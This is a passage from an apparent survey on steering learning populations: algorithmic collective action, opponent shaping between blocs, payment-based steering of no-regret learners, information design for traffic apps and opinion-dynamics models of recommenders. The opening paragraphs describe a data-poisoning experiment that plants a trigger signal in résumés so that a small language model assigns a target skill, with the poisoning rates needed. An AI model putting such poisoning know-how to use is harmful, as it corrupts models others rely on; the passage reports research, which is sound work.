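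Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, altering a random part of the training data. They then inserted the signal in all the test résumés and counted how often the model assigned the target skill. When they changed both the text and the labels, the model consistently assigned it with less than 0.5 per cent of the data altered, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they changed only the text of résumés that already had the target label, they needed to alter about 10 per cent of that class, or between 1 and 5 per cent of all the data. Changing only the text didn't reliably make the target skill the model's top prediction.

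These shares are far smaller than the effort game suggests a bloc would need. In that game, an anticipating bloc with 0.5 per cent of the population raises average effort by about 0.00001. The résumé collective succeeded because almost nobody else used its signal, so it had little opposition. It changed the model's answers for résumés with the signal, a much narrower goal than moving an average to which everybody contributes.

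Replacing the firm's whole model can take a much larger share of the population. The collective then has to cancel the gradient, of size G, that everybody else's data produce at the model it wants. Let H be the size of the opposing gradient that the members' data can produce. For a convex training problem, which has no misleading local optima, a share of G/(G + H) is enough. The collective therefore needs 10 per cent of the population if H is nine times G, and half if they are equal. It has leverage over the learner's update in the same sense as the single shaper in LOLA.

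The experiment leaves out the work of organising people, since the researchers altered the résumés themselves. Hardt and colleagues discuss this problem in a simple model, in which membership costs c, members receive a benefit equal to the success rate S(α), and non-members receive γS(α) without paying. Joining is worthwhile if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1, a success rate above 20 per cent is enough when non-members get half of the benefit, but no success rate is enough when they get 95 per cent. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) links this difficulty to research on free-riding that goes back to the economist Mancur Olson.

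Later work applies the idea to other platforms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers listeners who edit their playlists to influence a music recommender, and concludes that one altered playlist has little effect but many coordinated ones can have a real one. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) also mentions strategies for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

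A collective's influence depends on more than its size. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies collectives whose members carry out the common plan imperfectly, and finds that organisers may do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people. According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), a collective can also use its members' pooled data to choose a strategy and estimate its chances in advance, which may make larger platforms more vulnerable. This is plausible because the same share of a larger platform provides a larger sample.

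### Several blocs

Two blocs that each control half of the population are in the same position as the two agents in the original effort game, where LOLA raised effort from 1/4 to 1/3. Opponent shaping therefore works between blocs as it does between individual players, even if each bloc has a billion members.

Laurière describes the general model, a mean-field-type game, in which agents cooperate within their group and the groups play a Nash equilibrium against each other. As the number of groups goes to infinity, each group becomes negligible again. Shaping therefore depends on the number and size of the blocs, not the number of agents. If a bloc with half of the population splits into two equal parts, and nobody anticipates learning, its former members reduce their effort from 0.18 to 0.077.

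Moving early doesn't make up for a lack of size. *Linear-Quadratic Mixed Stackelberg-Nash Stochastic Differential Game with Major-Minor Agents* (Si, Huang and Wu, 2019) models a major leader, many minor leaders and many followers, which might stand for a government, companies and their suppliers. Si, Huang and Wu first work out how the followers respond, then the major leader's best policy given that response, and finally the choices of the minor leaders, who know both. Each minor leader moves before the followers but is too small to affect the average alone.

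Collectives on a platform may also have to act without knowing much about each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the model of Hardt and colleagues to several groups, each with its own share of the users and its own strategy. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on success that each collective can compute with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. They note that real movements often consist of separate groups with a common aim.

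### Market power

Blocs do good in the effort game because their members' work benefits everybody, but in a market, a bloc of sellers may profit by harming the buyers. In a made-up example, sellers choose outputs x_i, the price is 1 − m, where m is average output, and each seller earns x_i(1 − m) − x_i²/2. If the sellers are infinitesimal and act separately, each produces 0.5 and the price is 0.5. If one bloc controls every seller, it cuts each seller's output to one third and the price rises to 0.67. Each seller then earns 0.042 more, while the buyers lose 0.069 per seller.

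A bloc with half of the sellers does less harm, because the outsiders produce more when the price rises. If the bloc takes the outsiders' output as fixed, it produces 0.36 and the price is 0.545. If it anticipates their learning, it produces 0.40 and the price is 0.533, because they will replace part of whatever it holds back. In this market, learning awareness makes the bloc slightly less harmful to buyers.

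The same can happen between two blocs that each control half of the sellers. Without shaping, both produce 0.40 and the price is 0.60. If both use LOLA with η = 1, each raises its output to 0.44 to try to make the other cut back. The price falls to 0.56, so the buyers gain while each bloc's payoff per seller drops from 0.16 to 0.148. Buyers could fare worse if the blocs' policies can respond to past prices. Each bloc could then keep its output at one third as long as the other did, much as LOLA learners sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

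## Steering a learning population with payments

Unlike a bloc, which acts through its own behaviour and so needs a sizeable share of the agents, a designer who sets payments can influence a population without controlling any of them, because one change in the rules alters every agent's payoff at once. *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of ride-hailing platforms such as Didi and Uber, which coordinate large numbers of drivers with changing prices and subsidies. Setting payments requires authority, and *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) notes that an ordinary player often has no way to change another player's payoffs.

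Steering means changing rewards over time so that a learning population reaches a chosen distribution. The designer's agents are still adapting, unlike the Stackelberg leader's followers in the last section, which are already in equilibrium.

### The steering problem

Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, formulated this problem for mean-field games. A mediator, such as a traffic authority, interacts with a very large population for T rounds. Each round is a complete game of H steps, in which agents move among S states and choose from A actions. It proceeds as follows:

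1. The mediator sets a steering reward R^t, a rule that gives a payment of zero or more for each action in each state. The payment can depend on the population density μ̄^t, the share of agents in each state taking each action. The mediator doesn't yet know what the agents will do.
2. The agents choose their policies, whether or not they have seen the rule. Their choices determine μ̄^t, and the mediator pays them accordingly.
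3. The mediator observes μ̄^t and the path of one randomly chosen agent, with noisy readings of the rewards this agent received from the game itself.

The mediator never asks the agents for their preferences, so it doesn't have to ensure that they report truthfully. It assumes only that each agent's adaptive regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Adaptive regret is the agent's regret over the stretch of consecutive rounds where it is highest, rather than over the whole run.

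The stronger assumption is necessary because the mediator may change its target. Suppose it pays for one action in the first 500 rounds and for another in the next 500. Hedge, a common no-regret algorithm, chooses actions more often when their total past payoff is higher. After the first half, the first action's total is 500 higher, so Hedge mostly keeps choosing it until the end. Its ordinary regret is low, since either action alone would also have earned 500, but the mediator has failed to redirect it.

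Two sums measure the mediator's success:

steering gap = Σ_t [U(μ*) − U(μ̄^t)]

steering cost = Σ_t (average payment per agent in round t)

Here U is the mediator's utility, and μ* is the best density that the agents could produce by all following the same policy. If both sums grow more slowly than T, the average gap and the average payment per round go to zero. The cost is per agent, so the mediator pays N times as much in total.

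In the simplest case, the mediator knows the game and the agents care only about the payments. It can then use

R(μ) = μ* − μ + (the largest difference between μ* and μ)

which pays most for whatever the crowd neglects. The last term keeps payments from becoming negative. Suppose drivers choose between two equally good routes and the mediator wants half of them on each. If 80 per cent take route A, each driver on route B receives 0.6 and the others receive nothing. At 60 per cent the payment is 0.2, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

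This works because an agent that had followed the target would have earned more than the average agent, by exactly the sum of the squared differences between μ* and μ. In the example with 80 per cent on route A, this advantage is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Agents with low regret can't keep missing this advantage, so the crowd must approach the target, and the payments shrink as it does. If the agents learn by a standard gradient method, their adaptive regret grows roughly as √T, and the total gap and total cost grow at most as T^(3/4). The bound on the average per round falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

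### Exploring an unknown game

A mediator that doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another can't tell which densities are possible. Widmer and colleagues therefore steer towards a policy instead of a density. In each state, the mediator pays more for actions that the crowd chooses less often than the target policy does. This requires only the observed density. Once the crowd follows the policy in every state it visits, it produces the policy's density, which the mediator doesn't need to know in advance.

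To choose a target, the mediator keeps every model of the game that fits its data so far. It picks the model and policy with the highest predicted utility, and steers the agents towards that policy. If the policy is worse than predicted, the agents' paths show that the model was wrong. The mediator changes its target only when it has doubled its observations of some action in some state at some step. This limits the number of targets to at most H·S·A·log₂T, which matters because the agents need time to adapt to each one.

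With high probability, the gap and the cost still grow no faster than about T^(3/4). If the agents are sophisticated enough to play an equilibrium of the modified game in every round, the rate improves to about √T. These guarantees concern the very long run. For a game with only five steps, five states and two actions, the 90 per cent confidence bound on the gap is not useful until at least 270 million rounds have passed. Real populations may well respond much faster, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

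The method also requires that the crowd affect agents' rewards but not their movements. In a traffic model, for example, congestion could make a journey less pleasant but couldn't delay anyone's arrival. Widmer and colleagues leave crowd-dependent movement for future work.

### When payments can stop

If agents care only about payments, every density is an equilibrium once the payments stop, so the mediator only has to move the population to the target density. Agents with preferences of their own may move away from the target after the payments stop, unless it is already an equilibrium of the original game.

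The stag hunt from the section on anticipation has two such equilibria. If a share p of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4p and a hare hunter earns 1 + p. When everybody hunts hare, a payment slightly above 1 makes stag the better choice. The necessary payment falls as 1 − 3p and reaches zero once a third of the population hunts stag. Naive learners then continue to the better equilibrium without further payment.

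*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies such targets in games with a fixed number of players, assuming only that the players have low regret. Under this assumption, no fixed total budget is enough to steer them to the target, because they can keep returning to the equilibrium they started from and leave it only when the mediator pays them enough. In the two-player game used for the proof, each departure costs the mediator more than 0.5, so a budget of 100 pays for fewer than 200 departures, however long the game lasts.

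A total budget that grows more slowly than T is enough. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator pays each player who plays its part in the target equilibrium a small bonus α, plus 1 if any other player fails to play theirs. The second payment insures the player against the others' mistakes, so playing the target is better by at least α whatever the others do. A larger α speeds up learning but costs more. With the best choice of α, the average payment and the distance from the target both fall as T^(−1/4).

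This scheme is poorly suited to large populations. If 1,000 players each stray 1 per cent of the time, somebody strays in almost every round, and the mediator has to pay the insurance. Achieving the same bound with ten times as many players takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Widmer and colleagues' payments depend instead on how far the whole population is from the target, and their bounds don't depend on the number of players.

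### A permanent subsidy

Without payments, full effort is not an equilibrium of the effort game. A subsidy s per unit of effort changes the slope of an agent's payoff to 0.4m + s − x, so holding everyone at effort 1 requires s = c − a = 0.6. With this subsidy, average effort rises from zero to 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936 in the first three rounds. If the mediator ends the subsidy once everyone makes full effort, average effort falls back towards zero.

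The mediator therefore has to pay each agent 0.6 each round for a gain of 0.1 per agent. An outside sponsor is unlikely to agree to this, but the agents can fund the scheme themselves. If every agent pays a charge of 0.6 regardless of effort, incentives don't change, and each agent ends up with 0.1 instead of 0. The charge has to be compulsory for the same reason that a voluntary agreement on full effort needs enforcement.

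Other payment rules cost less. A bonus only for full effort would have to be 0.5 when nobody else works, but once everybody does, 0.18 is enough, which still exceeds the gain of 0.1. A mediator with the power to impose fines could avoid the expense by threatening to fine anything less than full effort slightly more than 0.18, and nobody would then have to pay the fine. Zhang and colleagues exclude fines by requiring payments of zero or more, as do Widmer and colleagues. With this restriction, only equilibria of the original game can persist without actual payments, a result that Zhang and colleagues credit to Monderer and Tennenholtz. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that in some games even a mediator that also sends players information can't reach its target with payments that fade.

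When agents have rewards of their own, Widmer and colleagues' mediator first makes them indifferent by topping up every action to the highest reward the game ever offers. It then steers them as before. The mediator has to estimate the agents' rewards from noisy observations, and it deliberately errs towards overpaying. Widmer and colleagues guarantee that the cost exceeds that of the top-up, which they call the sandboxing reward, only by an amount that grows more slowly than T. For several common classes of reward function, this excess again grows at a rate of about T^(3/4).

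The baseline can be expensive. In the effort game it is 0.18 per agent at full effort, the same as the cheapest bonus. But under this baseline, a mediator that wanted everybody in the stag hunt to hunt hare would pay each agent 3 per round forever, even though that outcome is an equilibrium and needs no payments. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines may be cheaper.

### Contracts for a whole population

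Economists have long studied a related problem in which a principal, such as an employer or a government, offers a contract to agents whose effort it can't see. *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents* (Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï, 2016) extends the problem to infinitely many agents. Each agent manages a project that grows with the agent's own effort and, in one example, also with the average effort of the others, whose effect has strength β. In the simplest version of this example, the optimal contract pays an agent 1 + β for each unit by which its project grows, although a unit is worth only 1 to the principal. The extra β rewards the agent for the benefit its effort brings to others. The principal recovers the money by lowering the fixed part of the salary, much as the fixed charge funds the subsidy in the effort game.

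Contract design is more ambitious than steering, because the principal looks for the contract that leaves it best off after payments. But it assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium at once, which can be a serious error over short periods. If agents in the effort game start from zero and take gradient steps with δ = 0.1, a subsidy of 0.6 raises average effort to only 0.46 after ten rounds. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner revises the incentives each season based on what it has observed, but the agents still play the new equilibrium immediately.

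Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents*, make two further assumptions that favour the principal. First, if a contract has several equilibria, the principal gets the one it prefers, whereas real learners might settle on another. Second, agents can refuse a contract only if its expected cost to them exceeds a fixed threshold. In the effort game, refusing is attractive because everyone else has accepted, and a fixed threshold doesn't capture this.

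A designer can plan incentives for infinitely many agents and apply them to a finite population of N. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* that the resulting error is at most of order 1/√N when rewards and movements vary smoothly with the crowd. Their algorithm simulates a population learning by mirror descent under given incentives, then calculates how a small change in those incentives would alter the outcome. It uses the simulated learning to compute the equilibrium, and the theory still assumes that the real agents play it.

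### Agents that understand the scheme

An infinitesimal agent that foresees the mediator's whole plan has no reason to resist it. The payments depend on the density, which the agent can't change, and each round starts afresh. The agent does best by choosing the highest-paying action in each round, which lowers its regret and so makes the population easier to steer.

Agents that coordinate on an equilibrium of the modified game are also harmless, and Widmer and colleagues note that they satisfy the regret assumption. But agents that maximise their joint income can exploit the scheme. In the example with two routes, if one company controls all the drivers and keeps 75 per cent of them on route A, the mediator pays 0.5 to each driver on route B. That is an average of 0.125 per driver in every round, and the payments never fade. The regret assumption excludes this behaviour, since a driver that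 always took route B would have earned 0.5. But that regret does not matter to a company that controls all the drivers and collects their joint income.

A company with less than half of the drivers couldn't do this. Independent drivers would move to whichever route paid more and restore the balance, so the payments would fall to zero. In this example, the scheme is safe as long as no bloc is larger than a single route's target share.

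### What the mediator can see

Widmer and colleagues assume that the mediator sees the exact density. But in games with several moves, a mediator may see only the moves that players actually make, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues show that such a mediator can't always steer the players if individual payments have a fixed cap, no matter how high.

The counterexample is a stag hunt in which n players move in turn and the hunt ends as soon as one of them chooses hare. The mediator wants to reward players for choosing stag while the others still choose hare, without also paying them when everybody hunts stag. It can do this only in situations that arise about 1/n as often as those in which choosing hare is beneficial, so the bonus has to exceed n/2. Steering is still possible if the cap on payments can grow over time, but the bound on the average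 payment then falls only as T^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

Large anonymous populations have an advantage here, because a mediator can estimate a density from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 drivers gives the share on a route to within about 3 percentage points, whether the city has ten thousand drivers or ten million. However, Widmer and colleagues' theorems don't cover sampling error.

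### A mediator with its own aims

U can be any utility function that varies smoothly with the density, so the mediator can use the same method to pursue the agents' welfare or its own profit. Corecco and colleagues used their algorithm to reduce congestion in a beach-bar game and to design auctions that earn the seller substantially more than the usual pay-as-bid format does.

A platform that keeps the fees it charges can do more harm than a cartel. In the sellers' market from the last section, a bloc of all the sellers raised the price from 0.5 to 0.67. If a platform instead charges independent sellers a fee f per unit, each produces (1 − f)/2. The platform earns the most at f = 0.5, which halves output to 0.25 and raises the price to 0.75. Each seller's profit drops from 0.125 to 0.031, but they still earn something, so they stay unless they have another way to reach the buyers.

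## Public signals, private recommendations and correlated equilibrium

A designer who cannot pay or command people can still influence them by sending them messages, as a navigation app does when it suggests routes. These messages change only what people believe about the world or about each other. Payments, by contrast, change what an action earns ("Steering a learning population with payments"), and some recommender systems change what people want ("Recommender systems that move opinions and preferences").

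### Recommending a behaviour to a whole population

Independent random choices average out in a large population. If a mediator instead tosses one coin to choose an action for everybody, the mean field becomes random.

In *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022) describe such a mediator. It first draws ν, the share of the population that should follow each policy, from a distribution ρ. It then draws a policy π from ν for each agent. An agent knows ρ and its own π, but not ν.

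Let μ(ν) be the mean field that results if everybody obeys. Then ρ is a correlated equilibrium if

E[J(u(π); μ(ν))] ≤ E[J(π; μ(ν))]

for every rule u that replaces each recommended policy with some other policy or leaves it alone. In words, no agent can gain by disobeying, even after seeing its recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium has to satisfy the inequality only for rules that always pick the same policy, so the agent decides whether to obey before it sees the recommendation. A Nash equilibrium is the special case of a correlated equilibrium in which ν never varies.

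An agent can also infer something about the population from its recommendation, because it is more likely to receive π when ν gives π a large share. Muller and colleagues show how a mediator can use this in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. If the whole population picks one action, each agent receives the usual payoff against that action, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the population is mixed, the payoffs are 1 for rock, −1 for paper and −3 for scissors. This game has no Nash equilibrium. But the mediator can toss a coin to decide whether to tell everybody to play paper, or to tell half of the agents to play paper and the other half to play rock. An agent told to play rock knows that the population is mixed, so rock is its best action. An agent told to play paper infers that everybody received the same message with probability 2/3. It then expects −1/3 from each of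 the three actions, so it has no reason to disobey.

The scheme would fail if the mediator announced ν publicly. If the agents heard that everybody was to play paper, each would switch to scissors. More generally, Muller and colleagues prove that if the agents all know ν, every ν drawn with positive probability must be a Nash equilibrium. A population that wants to dress alike can still use a public signal to settle on one of two fashions, but such a signal can only select among outcomes that were already stable.

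Private recommendations have limits too. If one policy is strictly best whatever the crowd does, a mediator can recommend only that policy, so the mean-field prisoner's dilemma still ends in defection. Recommendations don't help in the effort game either, because the earlier regret calculation shows that average effort is zero in every coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Learning without a mediator

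A population of no-regret learners can become correlated without a mediator because all the agents respond to the same history. A device could pick a past round at random and recommend whatever the population did in that round. Muller and colleagues prove that this device is a coarse correlated equilibrium, up to an error ε, exactly when the learners' average regret is at most ε. It is a correlated equilibrium, up to the same error, when their average swap regret is at most ε. Swap regret measures how much an agent could have gained by replacing one policy with another every time it used the first.

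Another of their games shows how weak coarse correlated equilibrium is. Let p be the share of agents who choose A or C. Action A pays p, C pays p − 0.05, and B pays 1 − p, so C is always worse than A. Suppose a mediator recommends C to everybody half of the time and B to everybody the other half. Agents who obey average 0.975, whereas an agent that committed to A or B in advance would average 0.5. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though anybody told to play C would do better playing A. Low regret alone doesn't rule out recommendations to play a dominated action. Muller and colleagues show that two particular algorithms, online mirror descent and a variant of fictitious play, eventually stop using dominated actions like C. Both reach coarse correlated equilibria without the Lasry–Lions condition.

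*Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) presents a population-based method for finding full correlated equilibria, called mean-field PSRO. The method keeps a short list of policies and finds a correlated equilibrium among agents who can use only those. It then works out the best response to each recommendation, adds these responses to the list, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. In an ordinary game, a table of payoffs between pairs of policies would be enough to find the equilibrium at each stage, but in most mean-field games it is not, because payoffs don't vary in proportion to the share of agents using each policy. The method instead runs a no-regret learner on the short list and uses the learner's history as the recommendation device. The equilibrium it finds may not be the one a designer would prefer.

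When a finite number N of agents draw their policies from ν, the actual shares typically differ from ν by about 1/√N. Muller and colleagues prove that, when payoffs vary smoothly with the mean field, obedience remains optimal to within an error of order 1/√N if either the crowd does not affect how agents move between states or the mediator chooses among finitely many ν. If neither condition holds, they prove only a bound of order N^(−1/4), because ν might assign some policy to so few agents that their numbers fluctuate widely. With 10,000 agents, 1/√N is 0.01 and N^(−1/4) is 0.1. Nobody knows whether the error ever reaches the weaker bound.

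### A road with an uncertain delay

In information design, a sender knows something about the world that the agents don't, unlike the mediator so far, and chooses in advance a rule for what to say in each situation. The simplest version, with one receiver, is Bayesian persuasion, which *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) credits to Kamenica and Gentzkow. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) shows that suitable information can reduce traffic congestion.

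Drivers with total mass 1 choose between two roads. The safe road always has a delay of 1. The uncertain road has a delay of y + s, where y is the share of drivers using it and s is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the navigation app has access to the value of s.

| What the drivers receive | Share on uncertain road if s = 0 | Share if s = 1 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 50% | 1 |
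| Public announcement of s | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Private recommendations | 64.6% | 14.6% | 0.896 |
| A planner's orders | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

No public signal can reduce the expected delay. If a signal leaves drivers believing that s = 1 with probability q, they fill the uncertain road until y + q = 1, and both roads then have the same expected delay as before.

A planner would take into account that each driver on the uncertain road slows the others there. Total delay is y² + 1 − y if s = 0, which is lowest at y = 1/2, and y² + 1 if s = 1, which is lowest at y = 0. The planner would therefore send each driver to the safe road half of the time if s = 0 and always if s = 1. But drivers sent to the safe road wouldn't follow the order voluntarily. They would infer that the probability of s = 0 is 1/3, so their expected delay on the uncertain road would be (1/3)(0.5) + (2/3)(1), or about 0.83,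 compared with 1 on the safe road.

Suppose the app sends a share y₀ to the uncertain road if s = 0 and y₁ if s = 1. A recommendation has to satisfy an obedience condition, which means that its recipients must expect to do at least as well by following it. For drivers told to take the uncertain road, the condition is

y₀·y₀ + y₁(y₁ + 1) ≤ y₀ + y₁

and for those told to take the safe road it is

(1 − y₀) + (1 − y₁) ≤ (1 − y₀)y₀ + (1 − y₁)(y₁ + 1)

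In each case the left side is the delay from obeying and the right side the delay from switching, weighted by how many drivers receive the message in each state. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, give the general form of these inequalities for a continuum of players and a hidden state. Here they simplify to

y₀² + y₁² ≤ y₀ and (1 − y₀)² ≤ y₁(1 − y₁)

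The planner's shares satisfy the first condition but not the second. Mean delay is 1 − (y₀ − y₀² − y₁²)/2, and its lowest value under both conditions is 0.896, at y₀ = 1 − 1/√8 and y₁ = 1/2 − 1/√8. These values give the shares in the table and about 83 per cent of the planner's improvement.

Sending 14.6 per cent of drivers to the uncertain road when s = 1 keeps the others on the safe road, because anyone who switched would risk a delay of 1.146. Drivers told to take the safe road expect a delay of exactly 1 on either road, while those told to take the uncertain road expect a delay of 0.739.

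More elaborate messages wouldn't help, because a designer needs to consider only recommendations that drivers are willing to follow. This is the revelation principle, which *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) applies to traffic. Varying the shares at random within a state doesn't help either, because the obedience conditions are convex here, as they are for any two parallel roads whose delays rise linearly. In larger networks the conditions are generally not convex, and the best rule is harder to find.

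The result requires the app to have information about s that drivers lack. Koessler and colleagues prove that if drivers know s and delays rise with traffic, every correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is a mixture of ordinary equilibria, all with the same delays. A mediator therefore cannot change them.

Not every driver needs to use the app. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020) allows a fixed share of drivers to receive no recommendation. In the example, these drivers do best by always taking the uncertain road, where their average delay is 0.896, the same as for app users who follow their recommendations. The app can offset this by sending fewer of its users there, which keeps mean delay at 0.896 as long as at most 14.6 per cent of drivers go without advice. If there are only 100 drivers and the app draws each recommendation independently,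 mean delay rises slightly, to 0.898.

In some networks, private recommendations can even achieve the planner's efficient outcome. In *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis study two roads that both become congested, one with a known condition and one whose condition varies. When congestion costs rise linearly, full disclosure and no disclosure give the same average welfare. Suppose the varying road is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than the other. Informed drivers would all take the better road, but the efficient split puts only 75 per cent of them there. If the app recommends that split, each driver has a 75 per cent chance of being sent to the better road, which is still half a unit better after congestion, so every driver is willing to follow the recommendation. Recommendations cannot achieve the efficient outcome if one road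 is much better on average and its condition varies little.

### Drivers who learn, compare notes or listen elsewhere

Drivers may not know the app's rule and may judge it by experience instead. *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling* (2022) studies how they can tell from past recommendations and travel times whether following the app benefits them. This is hard because a driver who follows a recommendation to take the safe road never sees how long the other road would have taken.

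In the routing example, an app can't bring long-run mean delay below 0.896 by earning drivers' trust and then changing its rule, if the drivers learn with no regret. A driver would have gained as much by always taking the uncertain road as by switching to it each time they took the safe one. Low regret therefore makes both obedience conditions hold on average over time. Because these conditions are convex, changing the shares from day to day is no better than keeping them fixed.

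Other settings are less favourable to the receivers. According to *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023), a sender can sometimes get much more from learning receivers than from receivers who know its rule. One possible reason, suggested by the game with actions A, B and C, is that an agent with more than two options can have low regret and still follow bad advice.

The same paper finds that, under a condition on the problem, it makes little difference to what a sender can achieve if receivers respond only approximately optimally, because the sender can make its recommendations more robust with little loss. In the routing example, ensuring that every driver loses at least 0.01 by disobeying raises mean delay by only about 0.0025. The app needs some such margin in practice, since drivers told to take the safe road are otherwise indifferent. A driver who believed that s = 0 had a 55 per cent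 chance instead of 50 would expect a delay of 0.978 on the uncertain road and ignore the advice. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies recommendations to users whose beliefs differ in this way.

Drivers can also learn about the road itself. This is harmless if its condition is drawn afresh each day, but not if today's condition helps to predict tomorrow's. An indifferent driver would then try the uncertain road to learn its condition. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis simulated two periods with a persistent condition of this kind. When drivers learned only from the app's messages, the app did as well as in a single period. It did worse when drivers on the varying road discovered its condition. In some of these cases its best policy was to promise full disclosure in the second period, so that nobody had a reason to experiment in the first.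 It also did worse when drivers could count the cars on their own road, because traffic that depends on the condition reveals it.

Comparing messages quickly undermines the scheme. Suppose one of two friends is told to take the safe road and the other the uncertain one. Together they can infer that s = 0 with probability 0.646, so the expected delay on the uncertain road is 0.823 and both should take it. Ten drivers who pool their messages can identify s about 96 per cent of the time. If everybody pools their messages, s becomes public and mean delay returns to 1.

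A single driver who learns s from the radio cuts their average delay from 0.896 to 0.823. Each driver therefore wants to listen, but if they all do, everyone's delay is 1 again. A rival app that publishes s would attract users and eliminate the benefit of the first app's recommendations.

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* considers a milder form of competition, in which a single receiver with two possible actions also gets signals that the sender can't observe. The sender doesn't know how these signals work, so it experiments with different messages before settling on a rule. Under some regularity conditions, its total loss from not knowing this grows at most as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average loss goes to zero. However, the source of these signals follows a fixed rule, whereas a rival sender could change its messages in response.

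In the laboratory experiment *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everybody information about past congestion was counterproductive in the short run. In the long run behaviour adjusted, and outcomes were more efficient when some or all participants had the information than when nobody did. Participants received data rather than recommendations, so the experiment doesn't test whether people follow them. It suggests, though, that the first reaction to an information policy may be a poor guide to its lasting effect.

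### When actions reveal information

A large player can inform the population without sending any messages. Suppose a haulage company knows s, and everybody can see which road its lorries take before choosing their own. To isolate the effect of information, let the lorries add nothing to congestion. If the company takes the uncertain road only when s = 0, drivers who see its lorries there follow them until the delay reaches 1. If it takes that road every day, it reveals nothing and has a delay of 0.5 on good days and 1.5 on bad ones. Any pattern in its choices works as a public signal, and its average delay is 1 whatever it does. An unobserved driver who knew s while the others knew nothing would average 0.75, so the company loses the whole value of its knowledge by being visible.

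*Mean Field Games in a Stackelberg problem with an informed major player* (Bergault, Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2023) studies this problem in general. The situation is drawn at random from several possibilities, and only the major player learns which one it is. The major player announces a strategy, possibly randomised, for each possibility and then acts. The small players watch its actions, update their beliefs and play a mean-field equilibrium among themselves. The major player influences them only through what its actions reveal about the situation.

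The action that best suits the major player in a given situation may reveal that situation to the small players, so hiding it sometimes means choosing a less suitable action. Because all the small players observe the same actions, their shared belief affects the mean field like a common shock, except that the major player chooses how the shock behaves. Bergault and colleagues reformulate the problem in terms of the beliefs that the major player creates, and prove that an optimal strategy exists. This strategy remains nearly optimal against a large but finite number of small players, whichever approximate equilibrium they reach.

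The proofs use the Lasry–Lions condition, which ensures that each pattern of revealed information leads to only one mean-field equilibrium. They also depend on the announcement, because without it the small players would have to interpret the major player's actions without knowing its strategy. Bergault and colleagues describe this problem as completely open beyond two-player zero-sum games.

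## Recommender systems that move opinions and preferences

A recommender system picks posts, videos or products for each user of a platform, and it may change what users believe and want as well as what they know. A navigation app, by contrast, changes what drivers know about the roads but not where they want to go. Because a recommender system reaches all its users at once, its effects on them may not average out.

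### From individual opinions to a density

Opinion-dynamics models describe how people's views change as they hear from one another. Let x_i be person i's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. A basic model is

dx_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j P(x_i, x_j)·(x_j − x_i)

where P(x_i, x_j) is the weight that person i gives to person j. In the averaging model, P is always 1. Everybody then moves towards the average opinion m, which itself stays where it started. In a bounded-confidence model, P is 1 if the two opinions are less than some distance r apart and 0 otherwise, so people listen only to those with similar views.

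If half of the population starts at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8, the averaging model brings everyone to 0.5. In the bounded-confidence model with r = 0.5, the two halves are too far apart to influence each other, so both stay where they started.

In a large population each person contributes only 1/N to the sum, so it is enough to follow μ(x, t), the density of people with opinion x at time t:

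∂μ/∂t = −∂/∂x [μ(x, t) · ∫ P(x, y)(y − x) μ(y, t) dy] + (σ²/2) ∂²μ/∂x²

The integral is the speed at which a person with opinion x moves towards the people they listen to. The last term represents random changes of mind of size σ, which spread opinions out. This is a Fokker–Planck equation like the one for Q-learners, with opinions in place of learned values.

### Adding a recommender

The simplest way to include a recommender is to add a push u_i to each person's equation. A designer who wants everybody to hold the opinion x_d can choose the pushes that minimise

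∫ (1/N) Σ_i [(x_i − x_d)² + ν·u_i²] dt

where ν is the cost of pushing. In the averaging model, the best average push works out as (x_d − m)/√ν. With ν = 4, the gap between the average opinion and the target halves about every 1.4 units of time, however many people there are. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) describes direct control of this kind as highly effective. In the large-population limit the average reaches the target, and opinions cluster more tightly around it when pushing is cheap.

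Real platforms can only influence people less directly, by showing them content. In a bounded-confidence model, people ignore content that is further than r from their views. With r = 0.5, a user at 0.2 ignores content at 0.8. But content at 0.6 can draw the user past 0.3, and then content at 0.8 can influence them too.

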